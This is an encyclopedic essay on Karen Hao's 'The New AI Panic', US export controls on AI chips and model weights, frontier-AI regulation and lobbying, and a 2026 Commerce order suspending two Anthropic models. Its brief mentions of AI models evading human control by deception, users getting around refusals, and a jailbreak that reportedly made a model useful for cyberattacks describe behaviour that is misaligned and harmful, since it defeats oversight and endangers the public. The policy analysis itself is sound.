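# Karen Hao's "The New AI Panic": fear of China, fear of advanced AI, and US export controls

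## The essay and the export controls behind it

"The New AI Panic" is an essay by the American journalist Karen Hao, published in The Atlantic on 11 October 2023. It was her first article for the magazine. Citing unnamed sources, Hao reported that the US Department of Commerce (Commerce) was considering a "blockade" on general-purpose AI programs, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Sources*, a notice in the AI news digest Ben's Bites, summarized the essay as a report on new export controls that experts thought could weaken American innovation in AI. Hao quoted some of these experts by name, including Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023).

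Hao had worked on both AI and China before she wrote the essay. Talking Biz News reported that she was senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review when the Wall Street Journal hired her to cover technology and society in China. She moved to Hong Kong for that job in 2022, and HKW's *Karen Hao* (2023), a biographical note from a Berlin arts centre, still placed her there in June 2023, four months before the essay.

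The programs at issue are called frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the current best and that people think could have dangerous capabilities. The magazine American Affairs describes them in more commercial terms, as the "best-in-class" language, image and audio models on which other firms build products. Those firms usually use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and get answers back without receiving a copy of the model. The developer guards the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers do let anyone download the weights, and their models are called open-weight, as opposed to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps.

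Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to American Affairs, the cost of this computing grows exponentially with a model's raw capability, which is why only a handful of companies could train frontier models. A government that wants to keep such models from a rival can therefore restrict the weights, which can be copied like any other file, or the chips that do the arithmetic. The United States started with the chips, which are physical goods from very few suppliers.

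### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence before a listed technology may go to a foreign country or person. Two American departments administer most of these controls. The State Department handles defence-related technical data, as Just Security explains, while the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the dual-use controls, including those on AI chips and AI models.

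The bureau keeps a Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code and a technical description. In its chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them, and extended the controls to the associated software and know-how. Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the reason and the destination. For 3A090 the main reason was "regional stability" and the destination was China. A second reason, anti-terrorism, covered Iran, Syria and North Korea. A seller did not need a licence for either reason to send the same chip to a buyer in France.

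A seller who needs a licence applies to the bureau, which reviews the application under a policy set out in the rule. The bureau reviews some applications case by case, but most applications to send the new chips to China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that the bureau would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, said this made the licence requirement a ban in practice. Because the law still allows licences, a later administration can start granting them. Brookings recounts that President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would approve licences for the H200, an advanced chip from the American designer Nvidia.

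Commerce has other ways to control exports besides the list of goods. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and sellers may need a licence to send them even goods that could otherwise be shipped freely. It can control an end use, such as a supercomputer in China, whoever the customer is. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software or equipment. It can also impose controls by writing to a company directly. Nvidia and its competitor AMD received such letters about their AI chips before the 2022 rule came out, and for a month investors thought the letters were the whole policy.

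When an American laboratory gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to another country, known as a deemed export. The 2022 rule exempted deemed exports from its new regional-stability licence requirement for chips, so that requirement did not stop an American firm from sharing the technology with a Chinese engineer in California. Deemed exports are much harder to handle for AI models, because the laboratories that build them employ many foreign researchers. In June 2026 Commerce told the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the country, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire described the order as a private letter that also covered remote use of the model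 through an API.

### The chip rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its chip rule on 7 October 2022 and phased it in over the following two weeks. The reasons it gave were mostly military. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. In the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. Both documents also mention a broader strategic concern, China's ambition to lead the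 world in AI by 2030.

The rule covered every buyer in China, not just the military, and applied even to an American company with a data centre there. CSIS explains this breadth by the failure of an earlier, narrower restriction. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. Direct sales ended, but the university kept getting the chips through shell companies and used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, made it even harder to tell military customers from civilian ones. According to CSIS, the Biden administration gave up trying to separate them.

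The control applied only to chips that met two thresholds. By CSIS's figures, a chip had to perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second threshold was meant to single out chips that work together by the thousand in data centres, where companies train and run large AI models. The control did not cover powerful chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles.

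Critics had objected that the September letters would help China in the long run, because Chinese firms that could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Chinese chip designers, giving those designers the customers they needed to catch up. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound as far as it went, and that it explained the rest of the October package. Besides chips, the administration restricted the American software used to design advanced chips, the American machines used to make them, and the components China would need to build such machines itself. The factory controls applied to plants in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. Americans also needed a licence to support production at some of these plants, which mattered a good deal because the machines depend on regular visits from the supplier's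 engineers.

The rule went well beyond denying parts to weapons laboratories. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel, and CSIS read the rule as an attempt to put that production line out of business. American policy had been to stay two generations ahead. CSIS described the new policy as an effort to push China below the level it had already reached, and wrote of "strangling with an intent to kill". Commerce never used that phrase, but it describes the scope of the rule more accurately than the press release does.

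### The tightening of 17 October 2023

Nvidia responded to the first rule by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that came in just under the limit on communication speed and could still do high-end AI work. On 17 October 2023, six days after Hao's essay, Commerce changed the rule to cover such chips. According to CSET's summary, it replaced the communication speed criterion with performance density, roughly the computing power a chip packs into a given area. A designer can slow a chip's connections without slowing its calculations, but it is hard to reduce density without making the chip worse. Nvidia said the new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as two less powerful chips for businesses and the RTX 4090, its best graphics card for video games. A year earlier, the drafters had tried to avoid affecting the games market.

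The licence requirement for high-end chips now covered more than 40 additional countries, partly because goods sold there might end up in China, and the controls on chipmaking machines expanded to match. The research firm Rhodium Group counted over 400 pages of regulation and thought one purpose was to deter chip companies worldwide from designing powerful chips for China. Most of the regulation was due to take effect on 17 November.

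CSET judged the update less than a sea change, which seems right for the hardware, but the stated purpose changed more. The law firm Akin told its clients in *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) that the rules aimed in large part to inhibit the development of "frontier" AI models in China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted by another law firm, Mintz (2023), said the goal of both the earlier and the new controls was to limit China's "access to advanced semiconductors that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". In 2022, when officials gave their reasons for the controls, they had presented AI mainly as something that armies and police forces use. A year later they still made the military argument, but they also wanted to hold back progress in AI itself.

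### Chips as precedent, models as subject

The essay appeared between the two chip rules, but it is mainly about a control that did not yet exist, a licence requirement for the models themselves. The 2022 chip rule was the precedent, and the changes of 17 October 2023 that CSET listed concerned chips and the machines that make them. Controls on models came later. In May 2024, people familiar with the matter described preliminary plans at Commerce to restrict exports of closed models, according to a report relayed by GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Considers Limits on Exports of Some AI Tech*. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) records that the Biden administration banned the export of closed model weights to US adversaries in January 2025.

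The export controls also came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. News of the letters to Nvidia and AMD broke on 1 September 2022, and the full rule followed on 7 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the public argument over frontier models came the following year.

Ideas about very advanced AI may still have played some part in the 2022 controls, though accounts differ. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power and AI policy, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that discussions of export controls "didn't really mention frontier AI" that year and began to in 2023. The background section of the 2022 rule supports his account, since it mentions AI applications and surveillance tools but not general-purpose models. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls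 Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* that officials had been closely following "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as their training runs grow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further and says that the Biden controls were partly driven by concern about artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work.

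These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Heim describes what people discussed and Miller describes what officials were watching. Some of the people who designed the 2022 rule probably already saw computing power as the way to much stronger AI, and justified the rule to the public with military reasons, which were also true and far more familiar. Transformer's claim is the hardest to check against documents from the time. If it is right, people in the government had connected the two fears Hao wrote about before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT or frontier models.

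Hao's essay argues that fear of future AI systems had merged with fear of China. Sumability's *U.S. Weighs Limiting AI Exports to China, Risking Conflict and Slowing Innovation*, an unsigned digest, summarizes the essay in five points. According to the digest, the United States is considering limits on AI exports to China because of the dangerous capabilities such systems might develop, and the limits risk more conflict between the two countries. The push to restrict frontier models owes much to an influential white paper published in July 2023. Microsoft and Google are among the companies behind the idea, and restrictions could benefit their business. Controls on models could also reduce collaboration between American and Chinese researchers and so slow innovation. They would be hard to enforce, since others can easily recreate a model and companies were already getting around the limits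 on chips. Some experts also object that the focus on frontier models distracts from regulating the harm AI does now to privacy, jobs and the environment.

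## How fear of advanced AI and fear of China came together in Washington

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that plays a large part in Hao's account, came out in July 2023, three months before her essay. It set out how governments might regulate general-purpose models that could endanger the public. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Four of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Two more were lawyers at Akin, and one of these, Kevin Wolf, had run export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017.

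Sumability's digest overstates the role of Microsoft and Google by saying they advocated restrictions through this paper. According to a note under the author list, authors do not necessarily agree with every claim, and listing an employer does not imply its endorsement. But people from companies that build frontier models did help write the paper, with more from OpenAI than from any other such company.

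### What the white paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

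"Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately defines frontier models as ones that "could" have dangerous capabilities. Its authors did not think the models on the market in mid-2023 had such capabilities, but they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might. The paper suggests a threshold of training compute as a first way to pick out the models to watch, and cites an estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be more than any model had used so far. It acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise to put into a law.

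They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would not be enough:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computing, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to other software.
- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways around the refusals.
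- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Copies spread when developers publish weights, when rivals reproduce a result (usually within a year or two) or when somebody steals the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

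The paper begins by proposing safety standards, along with reporting rules, audits and whistleblower protection to let regulators see what the laboratories are doing. To make companies comply, a government could begin with voluntary certification, then create an authority that can fine them, and finally require a licence. The authors compare a licence to release a frontier model widely to the approval a drug needs before sale. They also considered a licence to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release. But they thought licensing would be excessive for the systems of 2023, and would be justified only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

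### From a safety licence to an export licence

In Hao's account, the next steps came quickly. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which included testing their models before release and guarding unreleased weights. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. By October, Commerce Department officials were discussing controls on the models themselves.

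The last step, from safety licensing to export controls, is odd because the two kinds of licence permit different things. The white paper's licence is permission to release a model at all, at home or abroad, on evidence that it is safe. An export licence is permission to send a model to particular foreigners, and a model that is safe in American hands may still need one. The proliferation problem connects the two. If the worry is that a dangerous model will reach people no regulator can touch, whom the paper describes as "criminals and adversary governments", then an export control is an obvious thing to try. A footnote in the paper quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing regime under which the most capable models "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". Matheny offered this as a safety measure, and it is very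 nearly the policy Hao reported.

Other people were already making both arguments at once. An article that CNAS (2023) promoted in May warned that China's haste in AI could lead to disaster, treating the country as a source of accidents as well as a rival. That year, GovAI, Anderljung's institute, answered a White House request for advice. Its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended increasing the budget for enforcing the October 2022 chip rule and, in the same list, requiring developers to report large training runs.

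The chip rule of 17 October then made both arguments part of official policy. According to Rhodium Group's summary, the rule's stated concern was that data-centre chips could power frontier models with potential military applications. "Frontier models", a term from the safety debate, was now part of the case for restricting trade with China. The timing supports Hao's observation that the two fears had joined, but it does not prove that the term entered the rule through the white paper, since officials had been talking to the companies all year.

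### Who gains from rules on frontier models

Hao's claims about motive are harder to assess. A company may gain from a rule without having sought it for that reason, and the danger may be real whatever the company's motive.

The white paper itself gives some support to her argument about who would gain. It recommends that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. A company selling access through an API can do this quickly, but a company that has published its weights cannot. Anderljung and colleagues call open release "an important public good", but they think developers of frontier models may have to hold back until they can show that release is safe. Under such a rule, OpenAI could keep selling much as before, while Meta would have to change how it distributed its models. Audits and risk assessments also cost a small company relatively more than a large one.

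An export control could burden developers of open-weight models more than sellers of closed ones. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so it had few customers there to lose. A company that posts weights on the internet cannot choose who downloads them, so a licence requirement for China would in effect stop it from posting them. But the January 2025 rule covered only closed weights, not open ones. If the sellers of closed models had hoped an export control would shut down their open-weight rivals, this one did not. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a 2026 bill on catastrophic risks would similarly put expensive requirements on the closed laboratories and, in practice, none on open models. Its opponents still said that it was about "killing open source".

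The authors warned that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents" and wrote that the people designing it should actively combat this. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers. To guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to police it, they also suggested cooling-off periods for regulators who leave to work for the companies they regulated. People trying to capture a regulator would not usually include such advice. But the advice is easy to give, and it is little evidence of why OpenAI let four of its people take part.

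Hao also reported the complaint that talk of frontier models draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Others made the same complaint that autumn. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) argued that the idea of safety behind Britain's AI summit in November left out the automated errors that had deprived people of state benefits and the mistranslated testimony that had led to refugees being denied asylum. CNAS, a national-security think tank, made a similar point in *To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller* (2023), citing MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that had generated thousands of novel chemical weapons in a few hours while regulators were looking at more theoretical risks.

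Before Hao's essay appeared, Anderljung and colleagues had already answered in print the charge that they dismissed present harms. They wrote that present risks "should be urgently addressed" and that rules for frontier models would complement that work. They left specialised tools like MegaSyn out of their definition because they thought existing law should already cover them, and they called changing the law urgent where it did not. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article with the same main title, kept the focus on oversight and reporting for the most advanced systems. Acknowledging present harms doesn't quite address the critics' concern that legislators have limited time and attention.

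Some critics also doubted the danger itself. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argued that a mythology around artificial general intelligence (AGI) "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", a judgement that looks weak now that the models have improved. Biological weapons are a better test of the danger, because they were central to the warnings of 2023. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both cited them when calling for regulation, and reported that experts who had since studied the question more closely found that language models added no significant new capability. But RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* described dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions, and concluded that the risk had increased. One of the three was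 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download.

These findings are compatible because the models improved in between. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta, signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their signatures are weak evidence about biology. The RAND work is stronger evidence, and it suggests the early warnings were premature rather than invented.

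### Who shaped the chip controls

The two fears may have met before 2023, among the people who designed the chip rule of October 2022. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and at the White House science office. One was Matheny, who had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became technology advisers in the White House, were others. CSET took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

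In September 2020, well before the rule, Matheny urged Congress to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan, who wrote repeatedly at CSET in favour of chip controls, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. By 2023 some critics on the left had concluded that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and so to preventing extinction, had steered the Biden administration into a new cold war.

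The careers are much better documented than the motive. Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would keep democracies ahead in advanced chips, but someone unconcerned about extinction could have made the same argument. The officials who announced the rule gave mostly military reasons, and the failure of the earlier Intel restriction was reason enough for a broader one. Transformer is also not fully reliable on this episode. It says the October 2022 controls covered model weights, but controls on model weights came more than two years later.

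Not everyone worried about existential risk saw the rule as a victory either. Some members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded and staffed much of the work on such risks, were surprised by how strong it was. In the week after the announcement, they were asking whether it would slow Chinese AI by years or by decades. They thought that cutting trade in chips might make war more likely, because each side would have less to lose from it, but that delaying the moment when China overtook the United States might make war less likely. They also worried about cooperation on pandemics and climate change, and they could not say whether the rule raised or lowered the total risk. Their reaction isn't evidence of what Matheny or Buchanan thought, but it shows that fear of extinction does not automatically lead people to support chip controls.

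The two groups most likely played different roles. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the chips it runs on, as one of two sources of the American controls. People worried about advanced AI had developed that idea. Rivalry with China made the US government willing to use it, and would probably have led to some kind of chip rule even without the people worried about AI.

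The link between the two fears is much easier to see after ChatGPT's release. Transformer reports that senior Biden officials came to take seriously the idea that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) complained that the administration was staking most of its AI strategy on uncertain projections about frontier models. In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued, in Brookings's summary, that the right chip policy depends on whether superintelligence is near. If it is, the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability"; if progress stalls, the case for tight controls is weaker. Hao treats the merging of the two fears as a confusion, whereas Sullivan and Feldman connect them through a premise about how near superintelligence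 is, which one can accept or reject.

### The China argument in company lobbying

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how the technology industry has used the claim that the United States and China are in a race for AI supremacy that one of them must win. The evidence consists of advertisements, testimony, submissions to government, essays and interviews. The article does not explain how the researchers chose their cases, so it can show that companies used the argument and for what purpose, but not how often they used it or how much difference it made. A China specialist at the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

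The examples fit that description rather well:

| Who | When | What the China argument was for |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | No new limits on work such as facial recognition |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024 | Tighter controls on chips |
| A campaign site with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing |
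| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data-centre construction, more AI in government, looser copyright limits on training |
| Nvidia | Trump's second term | Fewer controls on chips |

OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Altman had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official decided that his account was a sales pitch.

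This complicates Hao's account, in which fear of China feeds a demand for restrictions that would suit the big developers. The same fear has been at least as effective as an argument against restrictions, and some of the same companies have used it that way. Wang, who signed the bioweapons letter in 2026, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025 that said "America Must Win the AI War". A company that talks about China wants something from Washington, but it may want either to be regulated or to be left alone.

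### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

The argument over motive resumed in autumn 2026. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier laboratories to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls this a "speed limit" and notes that Anthropic already waits 14 days. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture".

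Sacks had stated his position in September, after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to a system of government approval. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hao had used the same word in her title three years earlier, in an essay that sided with people who wanted more regulation of AI's present harms.

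Anthropic would probably gain from the law in some ways, since it can afford the testing and already follows a short version of the waiting period. But a rule about much stronger models binds whoever builds them first, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as the company then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The rule would slow the leader, though it would also keep close rivals from overtaking it.

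We can infer little about why Amodei proposed it from who would gain. Karpf, who thinks the industry should not police itself, was willing to grant that the concern was genuine and objected anyway, which seems the sounder way to argue. Anyone who distrusts Amodei because of financial interest would also have to distrust Sacks, whom Transformer lists as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nor can we tell whether the danger is real from whether the warnings are sincere. CEPA, a Washington think tank, said of the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models that the company's leaders might well believe their warnings but were wrong either way. Yet in the same article CEPA called the threat imaginary and then said that AI cyber threats "should not have been a surprise", which concedes a good part of what it denied.

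The two sides disagree about China much as Hao would expect. Amodei fears advanced AI more than Sacks does and wants tighter chip controls, while Sacks pushed to loosen them. Anthropic ranks Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome. When worry about powerful models spread inside the Trump administration in 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* predicted that one likely result would be a push for wider controls on chips to China.

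## Whether an AI model can be kept out of another country

Hao's essay raised four practical objections to export controls on AI models. The dangers were hypothetical, so nobody could specify which models to restrict. Companies would work around any limit the government set. Controls on open-weight models would damage research shared by scientists in many countries. And lack of a recipe is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, so keeping a chatbot from a would-be attacker might achieve little.

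These were predictions about a policy that did not yet exist. The US government has since written one rule on model weights, which it never enforced, and sent Anthropic one order, which it lifted within three weeks.

### Nvidia's A800

The essay's evidence for workarounds came from chips. In late August 2022 Commerce ordered Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. *The AI Lockout* (Chen, 2023) reports that this put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. The A100 exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit in the October rule. A chip needed a licence only if it met the rule's thresholds for both data exchange and calculating speed, so Nvidia could cut the exchange speed to 400, leave the calculating speed alone and sell the chip in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way.

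Slower connections make it harder, but still feasible, for thousands of chips to work on one model. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that Commerce overemphasized connection speed and underestimated what a developer could do with a larger number of less capable chips. A manufacturer could also understate the speed, or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust afterwards.

Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told a House committee that officials had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. By the time Commerce acted, Chinese companies had had a year to stock up. Nvidia's sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, but that figure covers everything Nvidia sold there, so it is only an upper limit for sales of the A800 and H800.

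### What the law can restrict

The most direct way to control a model is to add its weights to the Commerce Control List, usually with a threshold of training compute. The threshold lets a developer tell in advance whether it needs a licence, but compute measures the effort that went into a model rather than what the model can do.

Emily Weinstein, whom Hao quoted, and Kevin Wolf, the former export-control official who helped write the 2023 white paper, thought the government already had much of the power it needed. In an article for CSET, they pointed to "catch-all" controls, which date from the early 1990s and cover items that are not on any list. Under these controls, exporters need a licence for any American item they know will help someone make or use a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge, and so does deliberately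 avoiding finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a licence for a particular transaction by informing the company that it is risky.

A related rule bars Americans and American companies from helping anyone develop such a weapon, regardless of what they ship. The ban applies even if they use a foreign model or one that anybody can download. In December 2022 Congress let the bureau extend this kind of control to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. Weinstein and Wolf thought the new power could be useful if officials could not define clear technical thresholds for dangerous AI.

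A catch-all control answers Hao's objection well, because it doesn't require anyone to specify which models to restrict. But it depends on somebody knowing what the user intends, and a company that answers millions of requests a day seldom knows that. It also cannot apply to a foreigner abroad who uses a foreign model with no American connection.

Remote use is harder to control because, as Just Security points out, people can get answers from a model without having its weights. Similarly, a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import the chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law.

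### Where a compute threshold falls

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each about the size of a short word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to make a prediction and four to calculate how the weights should change.

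Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is just under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the company needs a licence. The total reaches the limit at about 41.7 trillion tokens, so the company could stop at 41 trillion and have a model practically as good as one trained on 42 trillion, whereas Nvidia had to alter a product to get under its limit.

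Unlike Nvidia, OpenAI had few customers in China to lose, so it had little reason to do this. The bigger problem is that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms as well as more computing. A later model can therefore stay below the threshold and still match an earlier one that exceeded it. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in RAND's work on biological weapons, took only about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

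### The rule that Commerce wrote and did not enforce

Reuters reported Commerce's plan to control closed models in May 2024, seven months after Hao's essay. *U.S. eyes curbs on the PRC's access to AI software* (2024), a later reprint in The Watch, described the plan as a new front in keeping American AI from China and Russia. According to The Decoder's *US may regulate export of AI models to China and Russia*, officials wanted to stop adversaries from using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and might use training compute to decide which models to cover. The controls would apply to the underlying software but not to applications such as ChatGPT. In September, Commerce proposed that developers report on their models, and CEPA expected the reports to help it decide what to restrict. The proposal did not distinguish between open and closed models.

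The AI Diffusion rule followed on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts that threshold at ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so the rule applied mainly to future models.

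In principle, a company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes how the exceptions divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access. American and allied companies could keep weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not have them. The bureau also claimed authority over closed models developed abroad if they were trained on advanced chips, as nearly all were. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would hear of this claim, let alone apply for a licence.

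Besides open-weight models, the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above the threshold, presumably because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. A foreign company could therefore free closed American models from control by publishing the weights of a stronger one. The rule also wasn't meant to stop people from using models over the internet. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), data centres approved under the rule could still offer access through an API, but they had to limit how fast data could leave the machines that held the weights, so that nobody could steal a copy.

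Commerce had therefore taken the objection about shared research seriously, and the rule would have done little of the damage Hao's essay warned of. But the exemption left a large loophole. The rule would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, both because the model was below the threshold and because Meta had published its weights. Closing the loophole would have caused the damage that the exemption avoided. In a separate article on open models, Just Security argued that a ban on exporting them would hold back American research, do little about misuse at home and still be open to evasion through theft and intermediaries.

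The rule took effect on the day of its announcement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, so the controls on weights were never tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau also promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

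### The order to Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) called the most powerful model in the world. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans.

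The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that a tester had found for Fable 5. The tester was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

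Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The government then lifted the order, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

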